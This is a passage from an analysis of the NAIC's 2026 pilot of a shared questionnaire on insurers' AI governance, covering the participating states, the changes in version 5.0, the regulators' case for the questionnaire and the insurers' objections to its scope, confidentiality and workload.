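When the states began the pilot, the form's definitions of materiality and risk assessment, its treatment of generalized linear models, and its wording on which models to include were still under review. Because these points help determine what a company reports, two careful insurers could have given different answers about the same model.

### The states and the companies

The NAIC cannot order a state to join a pilot, so it relied on volunteers. The draft project summary from February lists ten states: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Louisiana joined next, and California became the twelfth before the launch. California's entry mattered because it has the country's largest insurance market. New York and Texas, which also have very large markets, did not join.

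The number of companies is much less certain. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that Ommen told the Working Group at the December session that ten insurers would take part. The NAIC's minutes from August 2026 give the number of states but not the number of companies. Ten was also the number of states in the February draft, so someone may have confused the two. Even if the figure was right in December, it is probably too low now. The states were concentrating on their domestic insurers, meaning companies legally based there, and even one from each of the twelve states would make twelve.

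Houdek said in Insurance Business' *NAIC targets March launch for AI evaluation pilot* that each state would choose which companies to focus on, and that the states would coordinate so that no company received many inquiries from different departments. Alston & Bird (2026) reported after the Spring National Meeting that regulators had selected insurers by market share, line of business and how much they expected the company to rely on AI. By late April the states had contacted most of the companies they wanted and had some outreach left to do, according to Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026).

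Up to the spring, most of the chosen insurers sold property and casualty or life insurance, although the project summary had said the pilot would include health insurers too. Their absence would be a serious gap, because they reported the most use of AI in the NAIC's own surveys, and the Exhibit A row on whether a treatment is necessary applies mainly to them. The states may have added health insurers over the summer. If they did not, regulators will have learned little about how well that row works, even though automated denials of care are among the uses of AI that could hurt consumers most.

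### The ground rules, and what the states did

The states set five objectives in the project summary. They wanted to learn whether the questionnaire helps insurers explain their governance clearly, and whether it helps regulators understand how companies use AI and apply standard governance practices. They also wanted to improve the questionnaire, develop long-term recommendations for both kinds of examination, and identify what further training regulators need.

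Each state in the pilot could use the questionnaire in a market conduct examination, a financial examination or a financial analysis. It would explain the purpose to each company and protect the answers under its own confidentiality rules. Regulators would spend more time on high-risk systems than on low-risk back-office ones. The states would "attempt to maintain as much consistency as possible," but each could change the questions to suit its needs.

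The summary also allowed participants to take other action on AI during the pilot. California and Connecticut have since begun their own work, as Insurance Journal and Rodriguez reported.

Houdek described planned examinations and separate inquiries in the NAIC's August minutes, and the NAIC's official summary of the same meeting also lists financial analyses. An examination and a separate inquiry are quite different for a company. An examiner already on the premises can check an answer about claims software against a sample of claim files that afternoon, while a department that has only sent a questionnaire has to decide whether to believe the written reply.

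Insurers had good reason to take either kind seriously. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised companies to treat a pilot request like an early-stage examination inquiry. That advice probably made the answers more careful, but it may also have made them less candid, since a company that expects an examination has little reason to volunteer its doubts about a model.

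The summary called for monthly meetings, but by August the states had been meeting nearly every week to compare experiences. Nicole Crockett of Florida told the Working Group that strong collaboration between the states had made the process effective. She was speaking for a participating state, and no outside observer has published an assessment of the pilot's results.

#### Asking the companies

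The states began the pilot without a common way to gather companies' views. At the Spring National Meeting in late March, the Working Group expected to develop one during the pilot, according to minutes in a June slide deck from the NAIC (2026). By August it had a centralized survey, which each state was asking its pilot companies to answer by September 30. Some companies had also sent written comments.

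This late start probably made the workload figures somewhat less precise. If companies had known in March that regulators would ask about their workload, they could have logged the hours their actuaries, lawyers and data scientists spent on each exhibit. Any company that wasn't asked until the summer would have had to estimate those hours.

The Working Group shared more about the process. Its members and NAIC staff gave updates on the pilot at seven meetings in San Diego, including three held by actuarial task forces. The Working Group then heard a panel on AI governance trends on June 1 and another from actuarial organizations on July 22. Going by the minutes, the questionnaire got its current name between those two dates.

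### Columbus and version 5.0

The August 13 session in Columbus drew a large crowd, with people standing along the walls, according to Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026). Attendees heard that the pilot would continue through September and that a revised draft was coming, but they heard no findings from particular companies.

Coral Manning, who works for Houdek's department in Wisconsin, was scheduled to present the changes on August 31. Version 5.0 adds or clarifies definitions of materiality, risk assessment and direct consumer impact, and addresses generalized linear models by giving them their own columns. It therefore answers, at least in its text, most of the questions the drafters left open in February.

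The pilot's influence is clearest in the wording. The February draft asked for the number of "AI System Model(s)" in each business area, so a company could reasonably have counted either its systems or its models. Version 5.0 separates the two. Earlier drafts of Exhibit B asked about an "AI Systems Governance Framework" in some places and an AIS Program in others, so a company might have wondered whether it needed two documents. After feedback on this, staff rewrote the exhibit around the AIS Program.

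NAIC staff attribute updated questions in Exhibits B and C to the pilot. For other changes, they cite comments from earlier exposure periods or give no source. Insurers' trade groups had been asking for clearer definitions since 2025, so some of these edits might have happened without a pilot.

One of the new definitions also depends on an unfinished document. Version 5.0 borrows language on third parties from the NAIC's proposed framework for vendors of data and models. A different working group had only just opened that framework for comment at the August meeting, according to Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026) in *NAIC Report*.

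On September 17, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening the pilot. The February draft already covered machine learning, so the report most likely refers to the new guidance in version 5.0, which explains machine learning models and gives generalized linear models as an example. The guidance could still have a large practical effect on a company that had left such models out of its earlier answers.

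### The schedule for the fall, and the last documented status

The Working Group planned to open version 5.0 to comment for 30 days in September. In October it would hold a public meeting on the comments, use the companies' survey responses to write version 6.0, and open that version to comment for 14 days. After another public meeting in November, it would consider version 7.0 for adoption at the Fall National Meeting. The NAIC's minutes of the parent committee's August meeting record the same goal.

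The survey closed on September 30, which left at most two months to read the responses, revise the document twice and hold two rounds of discussion. PYMNTS reported that the NAIC had warned that some states might not finish their pilots by the end of September. What those states learned late could still go into a later edition, since the Working Group expected to keep revising the Supplement after adoption.

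A search of public sources up to December 5, 2026 found no record of version 6.0 or 7.0, of any survey results, or of a vote at the Fall National Meeting. The NAIC may have adopted the Supplement, changed it, or put it off. The last documented status dates from August 31, 2026, when version 5.0 was a draft before the Working Group. A comment period was to follow, and adoption was planned for November.

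### How much the pilot can show

Testing a form on real companies is a good way to find questions that they cannot answer as written. Trade association lawyers may object to a definition in principle, but an insurer's employee who has to enter a number will quickly find out whether the definition works. Because the states met so often, a regulator in Vermont could also learn within days that a company in Virginia had trouble with the same question. The design was sensible for improving the form, and a looser procedure may even have turned up a wider range of problems.

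The pilot should also provide some evidence on workload, though it will be hard to apply to the average insurer. Companies in the pilot often received several exhibits at once, so their hours would overstate the normal burden. Regulators also favored companies that they expected to rely heavily on AI, and those companies would have more models to report. But choosing companies by market share favors large insurers with compliance departments and existing model inventories. A small mutual company with two purchased models and no inventory might need less time in total but find the work much harder. The published plans do not show how the states would adjust for these differences.

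Comparing answers between states is a bigger problem. Suppose a life insurer in Iowa reports three high-risk models and one in Virginia reports thirty. The Virginia company may use more AI, but it may also have defined "high-risk" more broadly, answered a question that its regulator had reworded, or been more thorough because the questions came as part of an examination. With a common procedure, regulators could rule out some of these explanations. Ommen remarked in Columbus that several members of the Working Group were getting different responses from companies, but he could not determine why from a pilot designed this way.

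The pilot is also a poor test of whether a shared questionnaire saves insurers from answering the same questions many times. The states mostly wrote to their own domestic insurers and coordinated to avoid overlapping requests, so few companies are likely to have received the questionnaire from two departments. Insurers would then have had little use for the provision that lets them point to an answer already given to another state. The pilot is therefore unlikely to show how often a second regulator accepts answers given to the first, which a company licensed in thirty states would want to know.

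The states also did not set up a comparison group. They could have had some teams use the Supplement and others rely on the existing handbooks and the Model Bulletin's list of documents, and then seen which teams learned more about a company's AI. The results would have been rough, with perhaps a few dozen companies of very different kinds. A simpler check would be to give the same completed form to two examiners and see whether they pick the same models for follow-up. Without some such test, the evidence that the Supplement works will consist mostly of the opinions of the people who used it. Some of them also have a stake in it, since the Working Group's chair and two vice chairs come from Wisconsin, Iowa and Vermont, all pilot states.

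The pilot's stated objectives did not include checking whether insurers' answers were true. States that used the questions within an examination could have checked, for example by comparing a company's list of models with the software its claims department runs, and they may have done so. But a clear, well-organized answer that left out a model would still meet the first objective.

The version that regulators adopt will also differ from the one that companies tried. For each business area, Exhibit A in the February draft had one count of models with consumer impact and one of models with financial impact. Version 5.0 replaces these counts with six columns and adds an explicit request for a model inventory. The schedule included written comments and public meetings on these changes but no second trial. Some states that were running late may have used the new form, but most companies in the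 pilot probably never had to fill in the separate count of generalized linear models, though they could comment on it.

Outsiders cannot settle much of this without published results. State law may protect what each insurer submitted, but the NAIC could still release how many companies took part, their lines of business, the hours they reported spending, and the questions they most often misread or left blank. Insurers outside the pilot could use that information to estimate how much work the Supplement would take.

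## The regulators' case for a shared questionnaire

The regulators' main argument for the questionnaire is that examiners need to know where insurers use AI before they can apply the law, which they say already covers what insurers do with it. At a Working Group meeting in November 2025, Commissioner Ommen described the questionnaire as a way to understand "what it is that companies are doing and what controls are in place," InsuranceNewsNet reported.

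### The duty insurers already have

Version 5.0 of the Supplement, in the NAIC's August materials, opens with the principle that an insurer must obey insurance law when AI makes or supports its decisions. This principle is the strongest part of the case because it rests on existing statutes.

Mary Block of Vermont, a vice chair of the Working Group, extended the idea to AI agents. According to the minutes in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026), she compared using an agent to supervising a nonhuman employee and thought insurers should plan for an agent's failure or shutdown as they would for the loss of a key employee. The comparison fits the regulators' argument because an insurer cannot excuse an unlawful denial by blaming the employee who issued it.

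The same opening passage contains a larger claim, that insurers "must demonstrate to regulators" that they have appropriate, effective, risk-based oversight of AI. The Model Bulletin supports this claim in the states that have issued it. In Florida and Louisiana, the two pilot states that the NAIC lists as having neither the bulletin nor their own AI rules, regulators would have to derive the duty from general examination powers and governance statutes, which support it less explicitly.

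### Finding the models

An examiner can catch some violations without knowing that AI was involved, because a wrongly denied claim looks wrong in the file whether a person or a model denied it. Violations that a model repeats on a large scale are harder to recognize. If a model wrongly denies 1% of the 100,000 claims it handles in a year, an examiner who pulls 100 of those files at random has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the 1,000 wrongful denials. If any appear, there will probably be only one or two, which the examiner could mistake for an adjuster's errors. An examiner who knew about the model could ask for every denial it had produced.

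Until the pilot, the NAIC's surveys were regulators' broadest source of information on insurers' use of AI. The table's last column includes companies that were using AI or machine learning, planning to use it, or exploring it.

| Line of business | Year of report | Companies | Using, planning or exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2022 | 193 | 88% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% |
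| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% |

The first three surveys are out of date. The NAIC circulated the car insurance questions in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so the answers cannot reflect how insurers have taken up language models since. The health survey is more recent, but it is already a year and a half old, and the field changes quickly. The NAIC also surveyed one line of business at a time, so regulators never had a picture of the whole industry at a single date.

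Newer surveys of the same kind would still not give an examiner enough information. Published totals can help a commissioner decide whether AI deserves attention, but someone examining a particular home insurer needs to know which of its models can reject an applicant, how risky the company thinks those models are and who tests them. The Working Group did agree in December 2025 to use the surveys' definitions of "augment" and "support" in the questionnaire, according to NAIC minutes.

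The pilot has produced some evidence that regulators need to ask companies individually. A slide published by the NAIC for the Working Group's June meeting lists "a wide range of AI use across lines of business and carriers" among the early lessons. If use varies that much, an industry average is a poor guide to any one insurer. However, the regulators' public updates through August 2026 don't mention any violation found through the answers. There is fairly good evidence that the questionnaire makes AI use more visible, but its value for enforcement is still only expected.

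### One set of questions for many states

A shared document would also save each department from writing its own questions about AI. Ommen told the December session that consistency was a goal and that the questionnaire would build on the Model Bulletin. His colleague Amanda Theisen said that consistency across jurisdictions would benefit both sides. She also hoped that seeing the questions early would help companies anticipate what regulators might ask about new risks.

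In November, Ommen said companies that never receive a request could also benefit by using the document to begin a voluntary self-audit, according to minutes in the NAIC's *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025). This is plausible, especially for a small insurer with no model inventory, and it would require almost nothing of regulators. But it is a hope, since the NAIC's development plan from that meeting lists the idea as "Self-Audit?" and the states' survey went only to companies in the pilot.

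State regulators also have a political reason to show that they can act together. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to curtail state regulation of AI, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. The order was still a draft when the Working Group met in Florida. Hilton reported that Ommen responded by calling commissioners' authority to coordinate their supervision of AI "necessary, effective and consistent with federal law." A common questionnaire helps commissioners make that argument.

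The states' frequent meetings, and the collaboration that Nicole Crockett of Florida praised, are reasonable evidence that they can work together. There is much less evidence that common questions will stop states from developing their own approaches. Connecticut took part in the pilot but has proposed its own testing requirements, Rodriguez reported. Such requirements don't conflict with the Supplement, because a state could require tests and still use the Supplement to ask about the results. But an insurer in Connecticut would have to meet the state's requirements as well as answer the shared questions.

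Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's commissioner and the Working Group's chair at the time, told the November meeting that the pilot could identify gaps in regulation and inform the discussion of a possible model law. On this view, regulators would first find out what companies do and then decide whether existing law is enough.

### Matching the effort to the risk

Regulators answer worries about burden by pointing out that every exhibit is optional. Daniel Mathis of Iowa's insurance department expected examiners to use Exhibit A, the count of systems and models, more than any other part, and to use Exhibit C only when they wanted details of a particular model. He said regulators prioritize by risk and don't spend time on systems with little impact.

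Block also said that because regulators would use the questionnaire in examinations, the usual methods for deciding an examination's scope would still apply. Vermont expected to add the questions to examinations already on its schedule rather than call special ones for the pilot.

Early reports fit this account fairly well. On June 1, Coral Manning of Wisconsin told the Working Group that some states had sent Exhibit A, Exhibit B or both and were reviewing the answers, while at least one had gone on to Exhibit C. She also said states had been able to tailor the questionnaire to individual companies. But NAIC staff later acknowledged that insurers had often received several parts at once.

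The optional design lets examiners ask for less but doesn't require it. Examiners who understand a company's models can safely leave out most of the form, while others may feel safer asking for everything. Whether the effort stays proportionate therefore depends partly on the examiner's training.

### Why the pilot began with a broad scope

In February 2026 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, asked the Working Group to stop counting models that only augment a decision. Commissioner Houdek kept the wording. According to the NAIC's minutes, he said that the pilot should collect as much information as possible, and that the states' feedback would then help refine and narrow the scope.

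When the same trade group asked in December to exclude algorithms that do not make decisions on their own, Theisen and Block replied that such systems still influence the people who do. An underwriter who accepts every recommendation from a program has more or less let it decide. The Working Group also rejected a proposal from Anthony Habayeb of Monitaur, an AI governance company, to replace the model counts with yes-or-no questions. Dan Bumpus of Virginia objected that the answers would lack the detail regulators wanted. Mathis said in November that a template useful to every regulator has to be broader than some states need.

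Regulators also had to decide whether the questionnaire should cover insurers' finances. The life insurers' group suggested starting with market conduct and writing a separate document for financial risk later. Ommen answered that regulators wanted to understand AI across the whole business, and Matthew Gendron of Rhode Island argued that financial risk could not be separated from harm to consumers. Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff added that the drafters had considered eventually splitting the document but were keeping it whole for now because regulators were short of resources.

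A broad scope makes sense in a trial because regulators have to ask a question to learn from it, and they can drop it later if the answers aren't useful. Companies do the extra work of answering the surplus questions, so the plan is fair to them only if regulators then drop those questions.

Houdek never firmly committed to narrowing the scope. He told the March meeting that it was intentionally broad and "may be narrowed" as a result of the pilot. Version 5.0 clarified the scope more than it narrowed it. The draft qualifies its coverage of back-office tools, but it still covers models that augment decisions, explicitly requests a model inventory for the first time and makes clear that its guidance includes generalized linear models. The versions planned for the fall were the remaining chance to make cuts before adoption.

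### The new name

Manning announced the name change on July 22 and said it responded to feedback from many stakeholders. At the previous meeting, Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, had reported some confusion about how regulators would use the document in a market conduct examination. In February, Lela Ladd, a Wyoming regulator, asked whether it would create new regulations or requirements, and Romero replied that it was not intended to.

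The old name probably contributed to this. The company answers questions about its AI systems, but "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" suggests that a regulator will test them and reach a verdict. "Supplement" is more accurate, since examiners are supposed to use the document alongside their handbooks. The November 2025 draft already had the subtitle "Optional Supplemental Exhibits for State Regulators." The new name should make the document's role clearer, but an insurer still has to answer the same questions under the same legal authority.

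### Whether examiners can judge the answers

Even complete and honest answers are of little use to an examiner who can't interpret them. Version 5.0 asks regulators to maintain "a fluent understanding" of the laws on trade practices, claims, governance, confidentiality, financial reporting and rating. That is a lot for one person to know, since market conduct and financial examiners specialize in different parts of the list. Exhibit C also calls for some knowledge of statistics.

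A hypothetical fraud model shows why. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model flags 90 of those along with 5% of the 9,900 honest ones. The company could truthfully report that the model classifies 95% of claims correctly, even though 495 of the 585 customers the model flagged, about 85%, were honest. A trained examiner would ask what happens to those honest customers, including whether they wait longer for their money, while an untrained one might accept the 95% figure without asking.

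The NAIC recognized the problem early. According to its project timeline (NAIC, 2026), training for the pilot states began in February, before they sent any questions. By June their regulators had received multiple sessions on data science, compliance and governance, with more planned for the summer. These sessions and the weekly calls are evidence of preparation, but the published updates do not report how many examiners attended, how many hours they spent or any measure of what they learned.

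Staffing is a harder problem than training. In March, Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC told the Working Group that effective oversight requires enough skilled people to review reports, follow up on risks and enforce consequences. Her slides, in the NAIC's *2026 Spring National Meeting* (2026), list skills, staffing and the volume of reports among the matters a department should consider. She was discussing how to put the Model Bulletin into practice, but the same staff would probably have to read the answers to the Supplement. Consumer complaints may also add to departments' work. Romero said in August that regulators had heard consumers were increasingly using AI to write complaints, which can make it harder to identify the underlying problem and check the facts.

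The pilot tested this capacity only lightly. Houdek reported in March that most of the states had selected between one and ten insurers and that two had sent inquiries to more than ten. If the other ten states each chose at least one, and no company was on two lists, the pilot covered at least 32 insurers, well above the ten that Ommen reportedly expected in December. Twelve departments whose staff were meeting nearly every week could still manage that load. In ordinary use, an examiner in a state outside the pilot might be using the Supplement for the first time, with only one insurer's answers to review and no weekly call to join.

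## The insurers' objections

The insurers' trade associations have not asked the NAIC to abandon the questionnaire. Eight of them, representing life, health, property and casualty, annuity, mutual and reinsurance companies, wrote to the Working Group on December 5, 2025, two days before its session in Florida. Their joint letter, *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group’s AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA, 2025), offered help in making the questionnaire work and aimed most of its criticism at the plan for testing it. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose 275 member companies hold 93% of the life insurance industry's assets, had already sent its own letter and a marked-up draft on December 2. That letter, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (ACLI, 2025), accepted that regulators need to understand how companies use AI but called for a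 shorter document limited to direct effects on consumers.

Some of the insurers' objections concern workload, such as the effort of filling in Exhibit D or the chance of being contacted by several states at once. Regulators can measure both in a pilot. Insurers also object to regulators' power to compel answers and penalize companies for what the answers reveal. Measuring the workload could not settle whether regulators should use that power in a test.

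### Compelled answers and possible penalties

The associations complained that the pilot was "voluntary for regulators while compulsory for companies." A company could not decline if a participating state selected it. The associations asked that companies be free to stay out, that states use the answers only to gather information, and that no company face regulatory action or a penalty for taking part.

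The associations cited three earlier NAIC pilots that companies had joined voluntarily. These tested the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment in 2014, a questionnaire for examining insurers' computer systems in 2015, and the annual corporate governance disclosure in 2016. They wrote that insurers and other interested parties had fully vetted each document before its test began.

Regulators granted most of the requests for information about the pilot. Their February project summary named the participating states and gave an end date, which answered a complaint that the pilot had no defined duration. They also published a revised draft before the launch, but allowed only a few weeks for comment. After health insurers' associations pointed out that companies were busy with year-end financial statements, regulators said they expected to start after March 1, Hilton reported. They did not make participation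 voluntary for companies.

Whether regulators should have required insurers to take part depends on the pilot's purpose. Volunteers would have been enough to find confusing questions, since an unclear definition confuses employees at willing companies too. But the volunteers would probably have been companies with well-documented AIS Programs, so regulators would have learned little about insurers without one. Compulsion also makes less difference for a company already scheduled for an examination, because the examiner could ask about its AI even without the pilot.

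In November 2025, regulators stressed that insurers should expect the questions only as part of work already planned. The NAIC's *AI System Evaluation Tools* (2025), a point-by-point reply to comments, describes the questionnaire as "not a tool in search of an exam" and says regulators did not design it for a larger information-gathering exercise. Some pilot states nevertheless sent it as a separate survey or data call, according to the NAIC's published minutes of the June meeting. The insurers that received it this way have the best grounds for complaint, because regulators had told them it would not be used like that.

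ACLI's request on penalties was a little narrower than the joint one. It asked that companies face no "punitive compliance measures" during the pilot, and that regulators not rely on the findings alone in later examinations in a way that would unfairly prejudice those companies. Even this would be hard for a commissioner to promise. If an insurer's answers showed that a model had been rejecting valid claims, a regulator who had agreed not to act on the answers might have to leave those policyholders unpaid.

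Regulators could have made a smaller concession by promising not to penalize a company for a missing inventory or an honest mistake in a count, while keeping their power to correct violations of insurance law. That would have encouraged candid answers with little harm to consumers, but the NAIC made no such offer in the project summary. The regulators' updates through August mention no penalties from the pilot, although enforcement can easily take longer than six months.

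Insurers also worried that the questions would turn into requirements. Regulators replied in November that nothing in the document "should be construed as required practice." The sentence saying this in the February draft was garbled, and Commissioner Houdek agreed to revise it after ACLI complained. Version 5.0 contains the much clearer disclaimer that insurers wanted. But in the November reply, regulators also described the exhibits as the documentation they believed they would need for their reviews, so a compliance officer would probably prepare them despite the disclaimer.

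### Confidentiality that varies by state

ACLI wanted every state to give insurers' answers the same confidentiality protection. Its marked-up draft placed any response under the confidentiality provisions of two NAIC model laws, one on corporate governance and one on market conduct. Regulators replied that answers would get the same protection as in other market or financial inquiries. In February the pilot states said they "will leverage their exam authority," according to Mondaq.

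ACLI's proposal would not have worked everywhere, because a model law binds only in states whose legislatures have enacted it. An optional questionnaire cannot override a state's public records law. Relying on examination authority also leaves a gap, because examination statutes typically protect what examiners collect during an examination, and some states sent the questions outside an examination. Those departments would have to find another statute that protects the answers.

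The drafters made two modest changes. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, a marked-up draft from early 2026, replaces an instruction that regulators "be prepared to cite" their legal authority with an instruction that they should cite it. Insurers should therefore learn the legal basis when they receive a request, without having to ask. Version 5.0 also includes a statement that regulators will hold the information confidential under the requesting state's "relevant authority," a phrase broad enough to cover inquiries outside examinations.

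Neither change makes the protection uniform. If an insurer sends the same description of a pricing model to two states, the trade secret has only the protection of the weaker state law. Only legislatures can fix this, regardless of the pilot's results.

### One form for consumer and financial questions

ACLI argued that market conduct and financial examinations have different purposes, procedures, timetables and legal bases, and that the draft mostly suited a review of effects on consumers. It proposed a separate questionnaire about AI's effect on a company's operations and financial strength. Regulators replied in November that they wanted to explore whether the draft could also help financial regulators. They said they would keep the financial questions for the pilot and might reconsider them afterward.

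Some evidence suggests that the combination caused trouble. On June 1, Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, told the Working Group that companies found some questions for financial examinations better suited to market conduct or consumer protection, and wondered whether one document could serve both purposes. Her account was secondhand, so it is hard to know how many companies had this problem or which questions caused it.

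Version 5.0 partly separates effects on consumers from effects on finances. Exhibit A has different columns for models that affect each, and a financial examiner could delete the consumer columns. But a market conduct examiner still has to use definitions of materiality and inherent risk that the drafters took from the financial examiners' handbook.

The eight associations had also suggested that it would be simpler to test the financial questions on companies due for a financial examination in 2026. Those companies would be "natural volunteers," since they would be gathering documents for examiners anyway. Regulators did not make this a rule, but by June some states were delaying the exhibits to match their examination schedules.

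Some commenters wanted reinsurers and commercial insurers left out. A reinsurer's customers are other insurers, so many of the questions about consumers would not apply to it. Regulators declined, saying that the questionnaire does not determine which companies a state examines. An examiner can delete irrelevant rows, but a reinsurer cannot be sure the examiner will do so.

### Unclear terms

Insurers had more success with definitions. Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies told the June meeting that companies wanted clearer definitions and a tighter scope, and she welcomed the regulators' attention to materiality. Version 5.0 did much more to clarify the definitions than to tighten the scope. The table compares some of the requests in ACLI's marked-up draft with the new text.

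| ACLI's request | Result in version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Explain the difference between AI systems and AI models | Met, with separate definitions and counts |
| Remove questions about indirect effects | Met |
| Advise regulators to begin with Exhibit A | Partly met: they "may wish" to, and an example explains when to stop there |
| Accept a company's existing inventory in place of Exhibit A | Partly met: the company may suggest it and the regulator decides |
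| Accept approximate counts | Not adopted |
| Let the company choose which form of Exhibit B to complete | Not adopted |
| Leave out algorithms that do not make decisions on their own | Refused: models that advise a person still count |
| Use Exhibit C only for direct consumer impact | Refused: it still covers models with a material financial impact |

ACLI wanted to remove indirect effects, warning that they would bring in AI embedded in common products and quickly make reporting unwieldy. For example, a word processor that suggests the next phrase in a claims letter has some indirect effect on a customer, but an examiner would learn very little from a list of every such program. Regulators accepted the deletion somewhat reluctantly. On the February call, Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff said that the line between direct and indirect effects can be blurry and that regulators wanted to "cast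 a wide net" before narrowing their inquiries.

The new rules on materiality are a clearer gain for companies. Under the changes that NAIC staff summarized, an insurer no longer has to guess whether "material" means $50,000 or $5 million, though the threshold may differ by state. Suppose a reserving model could change an insurer's results by $3 million. If one state sets the threshold at $2 million and another accepts the company's own figure of $5 million, the insurer must count the model in the first state and may leave it out in the second, so it could not reuse one state's answer in the other.

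Several commenters also asked the NAIC to define "high-risk." Regulators declined and chose to rely on each company's own risk assessment, while reserving the right to ask how the company made it. This gives insurers considerable freedom, but if an examiner disagrees with an assessment, the insurer has no official definition to cite.

A search up to December 5, 2026 found no published trade association comments on version 5.0 or any later draft, so it is unclear how far these changes satisfied insurers and whether they now object to version 5.0's explicit request for a model inventory.

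### Requests from several states

The eight associations asked regulators to explain, before the pilot started, how the states would avoid duplicating one another's requests. Dave Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association raised the issue again on the February call. So did representatives of AHIP, which represents health insurers, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, who were particularly concerned about insurers owned by complex holding companies. Such a company may own a separate insurer in each of several states and use the same claims model in all of them.

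Regulators answered the objection about duplicate requests fairly well for the pilot. The states held regular calls and mostly approached companies based in their own states. Coral Manning of Wisconsin said in June that when a company belonged to a larger group, the pilot states coordinated to avoid asking for the same information twice.

In ordinary use, the Supplement does not require states to coordinate in this way. The main protection for insurers is the rule on earlier answers. In November 2025, regulators proposed letting a company note that it had already given the information to the same department. The early 2026 draft extended this to any state's insurance department and added that regulators "may accept" the earlier answer if it was still current and applicable. Version 5.0 keeps that rule.

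ACLI had asked for stronger wording, under which regulators "should accept" an answer from the past 12 months unless they had a specific reason to refuse. Regulators were right to be wary of a fixed period, since a company can change several models in a year and its inventory may be out of date after three months. But under the regulators' version, an insurer cannot know in advance whether an earlier answer will save it any work. A reasonable compromise would be to accept recent answers by default if the company confirmed that nothing important had changed.

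Different thresholds make it even harder for insurers to reuse answers. The insurer with the $3 million reserving model could not simply send the first state the answer it gave the second. States may also edit the questions, and a regulator who has reworded one could reasonably decide that an answer to the standard version does not apply.

The rule also does not stop a state from starting another inquiry. California, for example, made a separate request for information, which Insurance Journal reported in November 2026. If its questions overlap with the Supplement, an insurer could have to give one department the same facts twice.

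### How much work it is

In its November reply, the NAIC listed Missouri, whose regulators belong to the Working Group, and six industry groups among those who had raised concerns about the burden. Regulators answered that common questions would keep states from examining the same subject in very different ways. They also said they needed new questions because governance, which is central to the use of AI, is not built into their market regulation handbook.

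Some industry groups doubted that AI needed its own questionnaire. The mutual insurers' association was among those concerned that the document treated AI as riskier than other ways of doing the work. Regulators replied that this was not the document's focus. They wrote that their existing procedures deal with human mistakes and that AI may make different ones.

That justifies asking about AI, but the industry groups still have a valid objection. Suppose adjusters wrongly denied 3% of claims and the insurer replaced them with a model that wrongly denies 1%. The insurer could report the model's errors in detail, but the Supplement has no question about how often the adjusters had been wrong, so an examiner would not learn that the model had reduced wrongful denials.

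Neither the joint letter nor ACLI's letter contains an estimate of the hours or money involved. The states surveyed companies about their experience, but regulators have not published a measured figure either. The best available guide to the burden is therefore the form itself, which the changes so far have not clearly shortened.

The February draft of Exhibit A listed 15 business areas with five entries for each, or 75 in all. Version 5.0 drops the rows for legal and compliance work and for services to insurance agents, in line with ACLI's wish to remove rows that do not directly affect consumers. But each of the remaining 13 rows has nine entries, for a total of 117. Most companies would leave many of them blank, and the number of entries is only a rough measure of work. Still, an insurer that once had to count its models can now be asked to sort them by type, count them separately for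 consumers and finances, and list them in an inventory.

The inventory may not save companies as much work as some hoped. ACLI wanted insurers to be able to submit the inventories they keep under the Model Bulletin instead of filling in Exhibit A. The drafters allowed a company to suggest this, but they also included a request for a model inventory in the second part of the exhibit. If the regulator refuses the substitution, the company has to provide both the inventory and the completed exhibit.

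After comments from AHIP and others, regulators agreed in November 2025 to remove columns for data on consumer complaints. In version 5.0 they also removed a column from Exhibit D, but they added questions to Exhibit B about how companies explain their models, set materiality thresholds and oversee vendors' models. These questions are sensible, though they take time to answer.

### The dispute over Exhibit D

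ACLI's strongest request was to delete all of Exhibit D, the list of data that insurers use in their models. It said that completing the exhibit would be an "overly burdensome manual process" and that some of the categories were unclear or very broad. It suggested leaving questions about data to the NAIC's working group on privacy.

The complaint about the categories is justified. "Personal Financial Information" could easily include income, which has its own row. "Image/Video Analysis" is a technique rather than a type of data, and an insurer might list a photograph of a roof there or under aerial imagery. The drafters let the regulator ask for a data dictionary, which would resolve the confusion but require the company to prepare another document.

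The privacy argument is weaker. A privacy review covers whether a company may collect someone's job history and keeps it safe. An insurer could pass on both counts and still use job history in a model that produces unfair premiums for some people, so the examiner reviewing the premiums needs to know that the model uses it.

Regulators have kept Exhibit D but made some concessions. They can tailor its list of data types to a line of business, an option that staff linked to the row containing ethnicity and race. An insurer now names the relevant models only once, but must still complete a separate form for each line of business. Each form has 25 types of data and three columns to fill in, so an insurer selling car, home, life and health cover could have to fill in up to 300 entries.

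An examiner could ask for Exhibit D only for high-risk models by naming them in the request, though Version 5.0 does not require this. For a company with sixty models, five of them high-risk, this would remove much of the work. But the examiner might never see the data behind a model that the company had wrongly rated low-risk.

The pilot could settle this dispute if the states collected data on how long companies spent on Exhibit D and how often an answer led an examiner to ask a follow-up question. If a typical company spent eighty hours on the exhibit and examiners rarely used the answers, regulators would have little reason to keep it in full. But if the answers exposed a problem that the model inventory missed, insurers would have to argue that finding it was not worth the time.

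## The consumer advocates' objections

Consumer advocates object that the questionnaire offers policyholders very little. An insurer describes its procedures to a regulator in private, and its customers gain no right to know about, correct or contest a decision. Some of these advocates are consumer representatives whom the NAIC appoints to speak for the public at its meetings.

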